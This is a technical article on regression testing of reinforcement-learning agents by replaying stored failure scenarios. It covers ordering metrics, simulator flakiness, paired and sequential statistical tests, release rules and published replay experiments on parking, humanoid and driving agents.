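For recency, the positions of the three failures add up to 10, so the APFD is 1 − 10/24 + 1/16, or 0.65. For severity they add up to 9, which gives 0.69. Ordering by severity reaches all three failures by the fourth run, while ordering by recency takes until the sixth, so severity is the better choice for someone repairing the agent with time for only four runs. But recency reaches its first failure on the first run, one run sooner than severity, which makes it the better choice here for someone who needs a single failure to block a release, despite its lower APFD.

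A random order scores 0.5 on average, whatever the size of the set. The best possible score is 1 − m/(2n), which is 0.81 in this example but only 0.75 if half of the cases fail. Scores are therefore not directly comparable between sets with different failure rates.

APFD has no meaning when no case fails. *Reinforcement Learning for Test Case Prioritization* (2020), a separate paper with the same title as the one above, reports that earlier studies had counted such rounds as a perfect 1, which inflated their averages. If eight of ten agent versions pass every case and the test order scores 0.5 on the other two, the average is 0.9, even though the order is no better than random. The paper leaves out APFD for rounds without failures and ignores rounds with fewer than six tests.

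With eight cases, the difference between 0.65 and 0.69 means little. Three failures can fall in 56 different sets of positions, and 7 of these score at least as well as the severity order, so a random shuffle would match or beat it one time in eight.

Few published studies compare replay orders on learned agents. Uesato and colleagues compared sorting by noise first with sorting by recency alone, but they reported no numbers, so we can't tell from their work how much the choice matters. A developer can get better evidence by replaying every case once. The developer can then calculate the APFD of any order without running the agent again, and use the best order as a starting point for the next version.

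## Re-running the scenarios and judging the result

Once the stored cases are in order, the tester runs them on the current agent and on an earlier version for comparison.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the agent. Stop all weight updates, and fix anything else that carries over between episodes, such as the running averages that some agents use to rescale their observations.
2. Switch exploration off. If the agent will also make random choices in use, leave those on.
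3. Reset the simulator to the stored scenario and check that the values took effect.
4. Run the episode several times with different random seeds, using the same list of seeds for every version.
5. Record each outcome and its margin, and count separately any runs that crashed the simulator or never finished.
6. Run the earlier version on the same cases under the same conditions.

The old and new agents need to run on the same hardware as well as with the same settings. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reran 137 software tests known to be flaky, meaning that they can both pass and fail on the same version of a program. On the study's machines, 75 of them gave the same result every time, and 61 of those passed every one of up to 100 runs. A tester who ran the old agent on one cluster and the new agent on another could mistake a difference caused by the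 hardware for a repair.

Neural networks are another source of variation. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that the same language model can give different answers depending on the hardware, the software framework and even the batch a request runs in. Rounding errors alone can cause this.

Simulators can also give different results from one run to the next, partly because of rounding errors in the physics. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) also list the timing of parallel processes and communication delays as causes in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*. Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).

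The same disturbance may also affect repeated runs. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) warns that runs on a shared cluster may not be independent, which makes the usual confidence intervals too narrow. Alternating runs of the old and new agents at least spreads such disturbances over both.

Some simulators need no repeated runs. Biagiola and Tonella repeated runs only in their two non-deterministic simulators and ran each parking scenario once. A tester can check whether repeats are needed by running a few cases five times each. If each case produces the same trajectory every time, one run per case is enough.

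The test code needs a version number as well. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested video models that judge which of two clips is physically possible. They found that their scoring code had been mistakenly including padding zeros in its averages. Fixing this moved accuracy from 48.3% to 48.5%, but it changed the result of 11 of the 506 tests, even though the model was the same. Eight of those went from right under every setting to wrong under every setting, or the reverse. After any change to the test code, the tester should therefore rerun both versions of the agent.

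### What Gimitest automates

*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source Python tool that helps with steps 3 and 5. The tool works with Gymnasium and PettingZoo, two common libraries of reinforcement-learning environments. In both, the function `reset` starts an episode and `step` carries out an action. Gimitest wraps these functions so that the tester's code runs before and after each call.

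One of their examples is Lunar Lander, in which the agent has to land a spacecraft. After every reset, the tester's code sets the initial force on the craft. The code counts a failure if the craft crashes or drifts out of view. An optional logger stores every step and episode in a database.

After a reset, Gimitest runs the tester's checks before it applies the tester's changes to the environment. A check run at reset would inspect the state before the stored scenario is in place, so it belongs just before the first step. The tester should also make sure that the agent's first observation reflects the changed state.

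The tester still has to write the loop over seeds and the comparison between versions. Gross and colleagues have not studied Gimitest with separate simulators such as CARLA. It also can't yet run tests in parallel, so running 132 cases 29 times on each of two versions would take about 64 hours at 30 seconds a run.

### How many runs, and what counts as a failure

The formula for random testing also applies to a single scenario, with its failure probability f in place of the overall rate. With f = 0.1, the agent passes ten runs in a row 35% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs

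n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f),

which gives 29 runs for f = 0.1.

The table compares two rules for judging a scenario from ten runs. The strict rule counts the scenario as failed after a single failure. The majority rule, which Biagiola and Tonella used, requires at least six failures.

| Failure probability | Strict rule flags it | Majority rule flags it | Runs for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
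| 0.01 | 10% | almost never | 299 |
| 0.1 | 65% | 0.01% | 29 |
| 0.3 | 97% | 5% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 38% | 5 |
| 0.7 | over 99.9% | 85% | 3 |

Biagiola and Tonella counted only scenarios that the agent fails most of the time. That makes sense for comparing search methods, which was their aim, but it is too lenient for deciding whether to release a car or a robot. Under this rule, a car that leaves the road in three of every ten attempts at a bend would pass 95% of the time.

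The majority rule also hides decline. An agent that used to pass a scenario ten times out of ten and now passes five still gets a pass. Huo and colleagues saw the same effect when they ran each test under four settings and then deliberately changed how their code scored the clips. In 43 tests the model did worse than before, but the majority verdict stayed the same. Most of these had gone from four correct answers to three. (Their runs were deterministic, so the differences came from the settings and not from chance.)

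A tester who stores the number of failures, such as 3 out of 10, can apply a strict rule to dangerous cases and a looser one to minor cases. The tester can also see a decline that crosses neither threshold.

Some declines appear in the margins before they appear in the pass counts. Suppose a humanoid robot passes a scenario ten times with each version, but its smallest margin drops from 0.20 with the old version to 0.04 with the new one. The pass counts are identical, but the robot has come much closer to falling. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops a way to compare robot policies on measures of this kind, and reports that using them reduces the number of trials needed.

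Shortening a scenario can also reduce the number of runs needed. In delta debugging, a program removes parts of a failing test and keeps each removal if the failure still occurs. Valle and colleagues adapted the method to tests with random outcomes and tried it on an elevator control system and a mobile robot. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. If shortening raises the failure probability from 0.1 to 0.5, five runs of the short test are about as likely to show the failure at least once as 29 runs of the original. The original case should stay in the set, because the agent might learn to pass the short one and still fail the long one.

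### The selection effect and the control run

An unchanged agent can seem to improve when it is rerun only on scenarios it failed before. If an agent fails each of 1,000 scenarios with probability 0.1, a developer who runs each scenario once and stores the failures will have about 100. When the developer reruns the same agent on those 100, it will fail only about 10, as if 90% of the faults had been fixed.

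An agent can score better on the replay set without having improved, because the set contains only scenarios in which it was unlucky the first time, and most of that bad luck does not recur. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, which is unrelated to regressions in software. It affects any replay set built from single runs, such as those in a training log.

The developer can correct for this by rerunning the old checkpoint as a control. In this example, the old agent would fail about 100 times in 1,000 runs, with ten runs of each stored case. If the new agent also fails about 100 times, the developer has fixed nothing. If it fails 20 times, the failure rate on these cases has dropped by about 80%.

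This count must exclude the original failures for which the cases were selected. Including them would give the old agent 200 failures in 1,100 runs, or 18%, and an unchanged agent would seem to have cut its failure rate by almost half.

Which checkpoint to use as the control depends on what the tester wants to know. To find out whether the agent has learned to handle a scenario since failing it, the tester reruns the checkpoint that failed. To decide whether to replace the version in use, the tester reruns that version on the whole set of scenarios. If the developer has deleted the checkpoint that failed, the nearest saved one is the best substitute.

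Without such a control, nobody can tell how many of the 71 recorded failures that Xu and colleagues' final parking agent later passed reflect real learning.

Software teams commonly rerun a failed test and accept it if it passes on a later attempt, which has a similar effect. With up to three attempts, a scenario that the agent fails half the time passes 87.5% of the time. Because teams don't rerun passes, the resulting errors all favour the agent.

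### Comparing two versions

Suppose a tester runs the old and new versions once each on the same 200 scenarios:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 110 | 12 |
| **Old version fails** | 30 | 48 |

The pass rate has risen from 61% to 70%. McNemar's test checks whether such a change could be luck. It uses only the 42 scenarios on which the versions disagree, of which the new version passed 30 and the old version passed 12. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to pass any one of these scenarios. The chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would then be about 0.008, so the improvement is probably real.

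Treating the two sets of results as unrelated samples would give a p-value of about 0.06 and might miss the improvement. Both versions face the same scenarios, so the paired test can remove the variation that comes from some scenarios being harder than others. Kübler and colleagues calculate that for a language model with about 50% accuracy, where one answer in ten changes between versions, ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

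They use a one-sided form of the test, which looks only for decline. Its statistic is the share of disagreements in which the new version is the one that failed:

q = newly failing / (newly failing + newly passing).

Here q is 12/42, or 0.29. A value clearly above one half would suggest that the new version is worse.

Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping cases that are unlikely to change, since running them takes resources without helping to detect a decline. That makes sense for a quick check between two similar versions, but it is riskier for a replay set because a later round of training may break a case that has been stable for months.

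The test has little statistical power on small sets. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which a new method fixes 8 of 20 cases and breaks 1. The test ignores the other 11, where the old and new methods have the same result, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.04. If the methods differ on only five cases, the p-value is 0.06 even when the new method is better on all five.

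Three mistakes can make the result worthless:

- **Using the log as the old version's result.** Every case in the replay set is there because it failed, so none can newly fail. The test will then report an improvement even if the agent is unchanged. The old version needs fresh runs.
- **Counting repeats as separate cases.** Ten runs of 200 scenarios are not 2,000 independent scenarios. The tester can instead take the difference in failures for each scenario, flip the signs of these differences at random several thousand times, and see how often the total is as large as the real one.
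- **Treating near-duplicates as independent.** In the benchmark that Huo and colleagues used, each scene supplied two tests, so they kept the pair together when they resampled their data to estimate uncertainty. A tester can do the same with clusters of similar scenarios.

The 12 new failures still matter even if the overall improvement is significant. When Huo and colleagues changed their scoring method, accuracy rose by 2.6 points, although 114 tests got worse and only 100 got better. The number of tests with a correct majority verdict fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy rose only because the calculation excluded two-two ties, which had become more common.

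Some of the 12 results may be due to chance. If a tester ran one unchanged agent twice on 200 scenarios, each with a failure probability of 0.1, about 36 results would differ, with 18 changing from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass. The tester can check by rerunning the 12 cases, say 30 times on each version. If the old agent fails a case once and the new one fails it nine times, Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.01.

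### False alarms over many scenarios

Testing each scenario separately can also produce false alarms, about ten across 200 scenarios in which nothing has changed, at the usual 5% threshold.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of scenarios. For 200 scenarios, this lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.00025, which prevents nearly all false alarms but misses serious regressions. With 30 runs per version, a scenario that went from no failures to ten would not raise an alarm.

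Testing in two stages usually works better. The tester first flags every scenario that crosses the 5% threshold. With 30 runs per version, a rise from no failures to five is enough. The tester then reruns only the flagged scenarios on both versions and applies the same threshold. On average, the first stage produces at most ten false alarms, and about half of one remains after the second.

The second stage must use only the new runs. The tester picked these scenarios because their first results looked bad, so including those results would bring back the selection effect.

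### Rules for a release decision

The developer should write down the rules for judging the results before seeing them, since it is easy to find a reason to ignore an unwelcome failure afterwards.

With a large test suite, a rule that blocks the release if any run fails would block nearly every release, and the team would soon start to make exceptions. For example, 132 cases with 29 runs each make 3,828 runs. An agent that fails each case only once in 1,000 runs would get through all of them without a failure about 2% of the time.

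A more workable rule limits the failure rate for each case according to the harm a failure would cause. Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that the agent fails a case less than 10% of the time. That takes 29 runs without a failure, or 46 runs with at most one. A collision at speed would need a lower limit and more runs. These limits apply only to the stored cases, and the agent's overall failure rate needs separate tests.

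*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts for tests of language-model agents: pass, fail and inconclusive. The inconclusive verdict is for cases with too few runs to decide, and it suits reinforcement-learning agents just as well. Without it, a case the agent passed three times out of three looks as safe as one it passed 300 out of 300.

Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in the pass rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. That figure applies when the old version's pass rate is already known to be 90%. If the tester also has to measure that rate, each version needs more than 200 runs.

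Sequential testing reduces the number by checking the evidence after every run. In the version that the statistician Abraham Wald developed, the tester chooses an acceptable failure probability, such as 0.1, and an unacceptable one, such as 0.3. The score starts at zero and changes after each run:

- after a failure, add ln(0.3/0.1), or about 1.10
- after a pass, add ln(0.7/0.9), or about −0.25.

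For error rates of about 5%, the case fails when the score reaches 2.94 and passes when it reaches −2.94. The test can end after three runs if all of them fail, or after twelve if all of them pass. On average it takes about 23 runs if the true failure probability is 0.1 and 17 if it is 0.3, while a test of fixed length needs about 40. Bhardwaj reports a 78% saving in experiments on language-model agents, though this comes from a single-author technical report.

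*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) offers STEP, a sequential test for comparing two robot policies directly. It uses more trials when the policies are closer in quality. Either method is safer than stopping an ordinary test when the result looks good, because stopping that way raises the rate of false alarms.

A release policy can combine these checks. A confirmed regression in a dangerous case blocks the release. The developer reviews confirmed regressions in minor cases one by one, and the paired test must show no overall decline. Inconclusive cases get more runs until the testing budget runs out. Any dangerous case that is still inconclusive then should count as not passed.

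## What replayed failures have revealed in experiments

In three studies, researchers have rerun past failures on trained agents and published numerical results. Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes replay needs to find one failure. Biagiola and Tonella compared the number of failures found by replay with the number found by searching for new ones. Xu and colleagues reran most of three training logs, including the passes, so their data show how often a recorded result still holds.

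### The cost of finding one failure

Uesato and colleagues tested five agents on the standing humanoid and five on driving in TORCS. For each agent, they estimated how many episodes it takes on average to find one failure. They compared random testing, replay, and a failure predictor that picks the riskiest-looking scenarios from a large random sample.

| Task and method | Lowest | Median | Highest |
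|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, random | 60,000 | 110,000 | 180,000 |
| Humanoid, replay | 9,000 | 10,000 | 220,000* |
| Humanoid, predictor | 19 | 33 | 56 |
| Driving, random | 200 | 1,000 | 2,700 |
| Driving, replay | * | * | * |
| Driving, predictor | 3 | 5 | 11 |

Each row ranks the five agents separately, so the figures in a column need not belong to the same agent.

For the humanoid, replay cut the median number of episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of 11. Random testing took 77 hours per failure. If that time corresponds to its median of 110,000 episodes, replay would take about seven hours, and the predictor, which needed 33 episodes, would take less than a minute and a half.

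The asterisk on the humanoid result refers to one agent that passed every scenario it had failed before. The test then switched to random scenarios, which presumably explains the 220,000 episodes. Random testing alone never took more than 180,000, so the unsuccessful replay seems to have wasted at least about 40,000 episodes, though some of the gap may be estimation error.

There are no figures for replay in driving. Fewer than 20 past failures were on tracks gentle enough for the test, and the agents passed them all. In practice, testing would have taken as many episodes as random testing, plus at most 20 for the replay. Replay that found no failures therefore added few episodes in driving but many for the humanoid, where the set of past failures was much larger.

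The predictor learned from the same driving log, including failures on tracks too sharp to replay, and found a failure in a median of five episodes. A developer who can't rerun any of the recorded failures may still be able to learn from them which kinds of track are risky.

Finding a failure took 10,000 episodes, so only about one humanoid rerun in 10,000 failed. At that rate, the agent would pass a replay set of 132 cases 98.7% of the time. A tester should expect an agent this reliable to pass a small set, whether or not serious faults remain.

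The replay results cover only the humanoid, and replay was counterproductive for one of its five agents. Uesato and colleagues also tested the version of each humanoid agent with the lowest estimated failure rate, so the results may not apply to a typical checkpoint.

### Replay compared with search

Biagiola and Tonella used one agent for each of their three tasks and replayed the failures that remained after the 30% cut. For comparison, they ran two searches that altered past failures to raise the predicted risk. One used hill climbing, which keeps improving a single scenario, and the other used a genetic algorithm, which combines and changes many. The table gives the average number of failures over ten repetitions.

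| Task | Random | Replay | Hill climbing | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1 | 31 | 13 | 27 |
| Humanoid | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Driving | 1 | 13 | 11 | 42 |

In parking, replay found significantly more failures than either hill climbing or the genetic algorithm. For the humanoid, it found no more failures than random testing and fewer than both searches. In driving, it found about as many as hill climbing and far fewer than the genetic algorithm.

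The genetic algorithm found 42 driving failures and replay found 13, but most of the genetic algorithm's failures involved similar behaviour. Biagiola and Tonella grouped the failures by the car's trajectory and measured how evenly each method's failures were spread over the groups, from 0% if they all fell into one group to 100% for an even spread. Replay scored 76% and the genetic algorithm 7%. In parking, replay's failures covered about 90% of the trajectory groups and the genetic algorithm's about 49%. A developer looking for different faults to repair might therefore learn more from replay's driving failures, even though there were fewer of them.

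Some of the 42 may also be copies of old failures, since Biagiola and Tonella did not exclude copies from their counts. In the driving search by Xu and colleagues, most of the failures found were copies.

The failure counts are also hard to compare because each search proposed 100 scenarios per repetition, but Biagiola and Tonella do not state how many past failures they replayed. If they also replayed 100, the parking agent failed 31% of them. If they replayed all 206 that remained in the log, it failed 15%, and the genetic algorithm found more failures per run than replay did, though fewer in total.

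The majority rule also affects the humanoid and driving counts. A scenario the agent still fails 40% of the time would usually count as a pass, so the figures of 1 and 13 leave out many scenarios in which the agent sometimes fails.

### Whether replay and search find different failures

Two methods can find equally many failures and still find the same ones. To check for this, Biagiola and Tonella clustered the failures from replay and search together and calculated the purity of each cluster:

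purity = p² + (1 − p)²,

where p is the share of the cluster's failures that came from replay. An even mix has a purity of 50%, and a cluster with failures from only one method has a purity of 100%. The average was 68% when they compared replay with hill climbing, and 81% with the genetic algorithm. Those values correspond to clusters in which one method supplied about four failures in five, or nine in ten. Biagiola and Tonella conclude that replay and search are highly complementary and that developers should use both.

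Their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. They point out that purity was always above 50%, but with two methods it can never be below 50%. Purity also rises when one method finds more failures than the other. In parking, replay found 31 failures and hill climbing found 13. If every cluster contained the two methods' failures in that proportion, purity would be 58%. The measured purity for clusters of scenarios was 60%.

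The next table repeats this calculation for each comparison. The middle column gives approximate values calculated from the failure counts, and the last column gives the published values for clusters of scenarios.

| Comparison with replay | Purity if evenly mixed | Measured purity |
|---|---|---|
| Parking, hill climbing | 58% | 60% |
| Parking, genetic algorithm | 50% | 82% |
| Humanoid, hill climbing | 63% | 83% |
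| Humanoid, genetic algorithm | 68% | 90% |
| Driving, hill climbing | 50% | 54% |
| Driving, genetic algorithm | 64% | 73% |

Parking is the clearest case of the genetic algorithm and replay finding different failures. Hill climbing found scenarios much like those from replay in both parking and driving. The humanoid purity values are high, but they are based on four or five failures per repetition, and a cluster with a single failure always has a purity of 100%.

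The trajectories show a similar pattern. In parking and driving, failures from replay and hill climbing fell into the same clusters in different proportions. For the humanoid, hill climbing reached clusters that replay did not. Using both methods still makes sense, because neither was better in all three tasks, but a search may not uncover new kinds of failure.

### Agents trained in simpler environments

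Biagiola and Tonella then set up a case where they expected replay to do badly. They trained new agents in simpler environments so that the finished agents would handle their own past failures better.

| Task | Change in training | Episodes, before and after | Failures left in the log, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | No parked cars | 8,789 → 3,159 | 206 → 17 |
| Humanoid | Starting values vary by 0.01 instead of 0.03 | 6,965 → 1,141 | 270 → 318 |
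| Driving | At least two curves instead of three, and none above 130° instead of 170° | 11,274 → 1,445 | 194 → 13 |

With these agents, replay found an average of 1 failure in parking, 1 for the humanoid and 2 in driving. A search that started from random scenarios instead of past failures, and whose predictor used closeness to failure, found 3, 12 and 10. Random testing found 1, 1 and 0, so replay did significantly better than it only in driving.

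In parking and driving, replay's main problem was a shortage of cases. It had only 17 past failures to run in parking and 13 in driving, while the search could try 100 scenarios. If each past failure was run once, about 6% of the parking cases and 15% of the driving cases failed, compared with 3% and 10% for the search. Replay may therefore have been the better method per run until it ran out of cases.

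The humanoid had 318 past failures, but replay found only one failure. The humanoid's performance had dropped after the initial phase of training in both experiments, so many of its recorded failures may have come from a temporary decline in the agent's skill. In the simpler environment, the starting poses were also nearly identical, so a failure gave little information about which poses were hard. Either would explain why replay did no better than random testing in both experiments.

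Before running a long replay, a developer can check whether the failures cluster in one stretch of training and whether their scenarios look like all the others. If both are true, rerunning a sample of about 50 should show whether the rest are worth the time.

### How many recorded results still hold

Xu and colleagues examined logs from the same three tasks as Biagiola and Tonella, though the logs differ in size. They randomly split each log ten times, using 80% to train their failure predictors and 20% for testing, and reran the test scenarios on the final agent. They reran 4,547 scenarios in parking, 10,658 for the humanoid and 5,162 in driving, which matches the roughly 89% of each log that ten such test samples would cover.

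They report how many results changed in each direction, but not what share of the recorded failures still fail. That share can be estimated from the failure rate in each log, because every test sample had the same proportion of failures as the full log. In parking, for example, 2.6% of 4,547 scenarios is about 118 recorded failures. The agent passed 71 of these when retested, so about 47 still fail. The other figures in this table are estimates calculated in a similar way, except for the two rows of changed results.

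| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded failures rerun | 118 | 743 | 592 |
| Recorded as failed, now passed | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Recorded as failed, failed again | 47 (40%) | 304 (41%) | 365 (62%) |
| Recorded passes rerun | 4,429 | 9,915 | 4,570 |
| Recorded as passed, now failed | 20 (0.5%) | 406 (4%) | 291 (6%) |
| All current failures | 67 | 710 | 656 |
| Share of current failures recorded as passes | 30% | 57% | 44% |

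In every task, scenarios recorded as failures were far more likely to fail on replay than scenarios recorded as passes. But there were so many more recorded passes that they still accounted for a large share of the current failures. For the humanoid, replaying all 743 recorded failures would find about 304 failing scenarios and miss 406 others from the same log.

Rerunning the recorded passes as well would reveal about one failure per 220 runs in parking, one per 24 for the humanoid, and one per 16 in driving. This would be slow in parking, but for the humanoid and driving, a random sample of passes is a useful addition to the replay set.

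### How much of the change is chance

Because each of these labels comes from a single run, a changed result need not mean that the agent has changed.

The humanoid figures could even come from an agent that had learned nothing. Suppose an agent fails 40% of the time in 17% of scenarios and never fails in the rest. Its overall failure rate is 6.8%, close to the 7.0% in the log. If it ran every scenario twice, it would fail the second run in 40% of the scenarios it had failed the first time and in about 4% of those it had passed. About 60% of the second-run failures would be in scenarios it had passed the first time. All these values are close to the real ones.

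The direction of the changes better indicates whether the old labels are outdated or were due to chance. For the humanoid, 406 scenarios changed from pass to fail and 439 from fail to pass. Under McNemar's test, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in four. Many of the humanoid's old labels may therefore have been due to chance, and few may be outdated.

In parking, 71 scenarios improved and 20 got worse. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in a million times. Biagiola and Tonella also treated the parking simulator as deterministic, so the differences there more likely come from changes in the policy or from exploratory actions during training.

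In driving, by contrast, the failure rate rose from 11.5% in the log to 12.8% for the final agent, which failed 291 scenarios logged as passes and passed 227 logged as failures. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.005. The increase is surprising because a log that includes weaker checkpoints and exploratory actions would normally show a higher failure rate than the finished agent. Xu and colleagues do not explain it. Rerunning the last few checkpoints on the same tracks would show whether the agent got worse late in training.

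Testers first have to rerun each case in a replay set, whether its failure label is outdated or resulted from chance, but the distinction matters when they decide which cases to drop. A parking scenario that now passes under a deterministic policy will keep passing until the agent changes, while a humanoid scenario that passes once may fail on the next attempt.

### Why replay scored zero for novel failures

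Xu and colleagues also gave each of their test-generation methods 50 simulator runs and counted novel failures, meaning failures in scenarios that do not match any the log records as failed. Replay scored zero because it runs only scenarios recorded as failed. It would have scored zero even if the agent had failed all 50 runs.

At the shares above, replaying 50 cases in each environment would produce roughly 20 failures in parking, 20 for the humanoid and 31 in driving. A developer would want to know about these faults before a release. Xu and colleagues describe replay as a measure of rediscovery and use the definition to avoid crediting searches for failures already on record, but they do not deny that such failures matter to developers.

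Under this definition, a scenario logged as passed counts as novel if it later fails, even though the developer already had it on file. An old failure also becomes novel if a car's starting position moves by a thousandth of a unit, even if the agent makes the same mistake. A novelty score is useful for comparing search methods, but not for deciding whether to run a replay.

### What the experiments support together

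The studies used different measures, but each allows a rough comparison between replay and random testing. The table shows how many times more often agents failed on replayed past failures than on random scenarios. For Xu and colleagues, the comparison is with scenarios drawn from the whole log.

| Task | Uesato and colleagues | Biagiola and Tonella | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | not tested | 15 to 31 | 27 |
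| Humanoid | 11 | 1 or less | 6 |
| Driving | no figure | 7 to 13 | 5 |

All of these ratios are rough calculations. The ranges for Biagiola and Tonella depend on whether they replayed 100 cases or the whole set. Their random baseline is an average of one failure in 100, which has been rounded, so the true ratios could be much higher or lower.

In most cases, a tester with a limited number of runs will find a failure sooner by starting with past failures. The advantage is largest in parking, where the layout strongly affects how hard the task is and chance plays little part. It is least dependable for the humanoid, where the starting poses differ only slightly and one study found no advantage. The majority rule can't fully explain that result. Even if every past failure still had a 40% chance of recurring, about 17 in 100 would have met the rule's threshold, but Biagiola and Tonella found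 only one. Their agent probably differed from the one that Xu and colleagues tested.

The evidence does not support ending the tests after replaying past failures. In the logs of Xu and colleagues, between 30% and 57% of the scenarios the agent currently failed had been recorded as passes, so replaying only the recorded failures would miss them. These figures cover only scenarios the agent had already met in training. The searches also found failures where replay found almost none.

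The studies also leave unclear how much results vary between agents. Biagiola and Tonella and Xu and colleagues based each comparison on one agent per task. Only Uesato and colleagues tested several agents on the same task, and replay took between 9,000 and 220,000 episodes for the humanoid, depending on the agent.

All three studies tested agents on failures from the agents' own training. None tracked a stored set of failures across several releases, so they offer no direct evidence of how well such a set catches faults introduced by later updates. A developer who keeps the results of each replay, including the version tested and the number of failures per case, would have data that these experiments lack.

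## Why an agent can pass every known case and still fail

An agent that passes its whole replay set can still fail on a new scenario, for four reasons. The stored cases may be too few to represent the scenarios it will meet. The agent may have adapted to those cases without learning the general skill. Later training may have broken something that used to work. Finally, the agent may now be good enough to reach situations that earlier versions never reached, and fail there.

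### What a pass implies

Suppose an agent will meet 1,000 parking scenarios, all equally common, and either always passes or always fails each one. The developer has stored 20 past failures, and the agent now passes all of them. Its overall failure rate is

p = w · p_stored + (1 − w) · p_other,

where w is the share of the scenarios that are in the replay set. Here w is 0.02 and p_stored is 0. The agent might pass all of the other 980 scenarios or fail all of them, so its failure rate could be anything from 0 to 98%.

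If the developer instead draws 20 scenarios at random and the agent passes them all, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 14%. An agent that failed 14% of scenarios would pass all 20 only about 5% of the time. The same number of runs now supports this estimate because every failing scenario had a chance of being drawn.

Neither test limits how bad the worst case can be. Suppose one of the 1,000 scenarios always ends in a high-speed collision. A set of 300 random runs would miss it more than two-thirds of the time. A tester would then correctly estimate a failure rate below 1%, but the agent would still crash every time it met that scenario.

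A clean replay would be stronger evidence if the developer could assume that the agent fails stored cases at least as often as other scenarios. The agent's overall failure rate would then be no higher than its rate on the stored cases. This assumption held in most of the experiments that compared replay with random testing, but any of the four causes can make it false, and the developer can't tell from the replay results alone whether it still holds.

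Agents with no recorded failures can also differ in reliability. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 humanoid checkpoints, and 36 never failed during random testing, so the results could not rank those 36. Their failure predictor let them pick a checkpoint that was over three times as robust.

### The stored cases are a small sample

In the parking task, the goal can be any of 20 slots, and each of the other 19 can be occupied or empty, which gives 20 × 2^19 (about 10.5 million) arrangements. Rounding the heading to the nearest 10 degrees gives 36 values, and rounding the starting position to whole units gives 21 × 11 = 231. Multiplying these gives about 87 billion scenarios. Biagiola and Tonella's 8,789 training episodes cover at most one in ten million of them, and the 206 stored failures cover about one in 420 million.

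The area around a single stored failure is nearly empty too. The table counts the neighbours of a scenario with the goal at slot 20, cars in slots 3, 5, 6, 8, 13 and 19, and the agent's car at the centre with a heading of 0. A neighbour is a scenario that differs from this one in one respect.

| Change | Neighbours |
|---|---|
| Another free slot as the goal | 13 |
| Another heading | 35 |
| One parked car more or fewer | 19 |
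| Another x position | 20 |
| Another y position | 10 |
| **Total** | **97** |

Changing two things at once adds about 3,750 more. If training draws scenarios evenly from the whole range, the chance that the rest of the log contains any of the 97 is about one in 100,000.

Biagiola and Tonella use this scenario to illustrate the danger. An agent that failed it in training may have learned to pass it since, but might fail again if the car starts facing the opposite way, because it then has to turn round before it can park. (This is a hypothetical example, not a result from their tests.)

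The count exaggerates the problem, because many of these differences hardly matter. A car parked ten slots from the goal may have no effect. But even if the outcome depended only on the goal, the starting position, the heading and whether the two slots beside the goal are occupied, there would still be about 665,000 scenarios, of which the log covers at most 1.3% and the stored failures 0.03%.

A neural network usually chooses similar actions in similar situations, so passing one scenario is some evidence that the agent will pass very similar ones. It is no evidence about isolated failures like those Lin and colleagues found.

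A small set of past failures can reveal little about an agent. Uesato and colleagues' driving agents passed the few past failures that could be replayed, but still failed on random tracks.

### The agent learned the cases but not the skill

An agent's reward depends only on how it does in the scenarios it trains on, so a rule that works only in those scenarios earns as much reward as a general skill. In a game with ten fixed levels, for example, an agent could learn to jump whenever a certain piece of background appears, which would be useless on a new level.

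In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured how many levels an agent must train on before it stops passing those levels and failing new ones. They built CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. A program generates each level from a seed, so the supply is practically unlimited.

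The researchers trained eight agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels. A ninth agent got a new random level in every episode and saw about two million levels in total. All nine trained for 256 million time steps, and the whole experiment was run five times. The researchers then tested the agents on unseen levels from the same generator, so harder test levels can't explain any drop in performance.

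Agents that had trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on. The gap was still noticeable at 16,000 levels, and the agent with unlimited levels did best. In a harder version with several coins per level, the gap persisted up to about 4,000 levels. Beyond a certain point, agents that trained on more levels also did better on their training levels.

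Larger networks and standard methods against overfitting, such as penalising large weights, narrowed the gap. Of the methods Cobbe and colleagues tried on a set of 500 levels, adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped most.

These experiments apply only partly to a replay set. When every training episode uses a new scenario, as in the parking task, an agent is very unlikely to have memorised a stored case it has met only once. Memorisation is a much greater risk if the developer then trains the agent on the replay set. The CoinRun agents were still overfitting with a training set about twenty times as large as a replay set of 206 cases.

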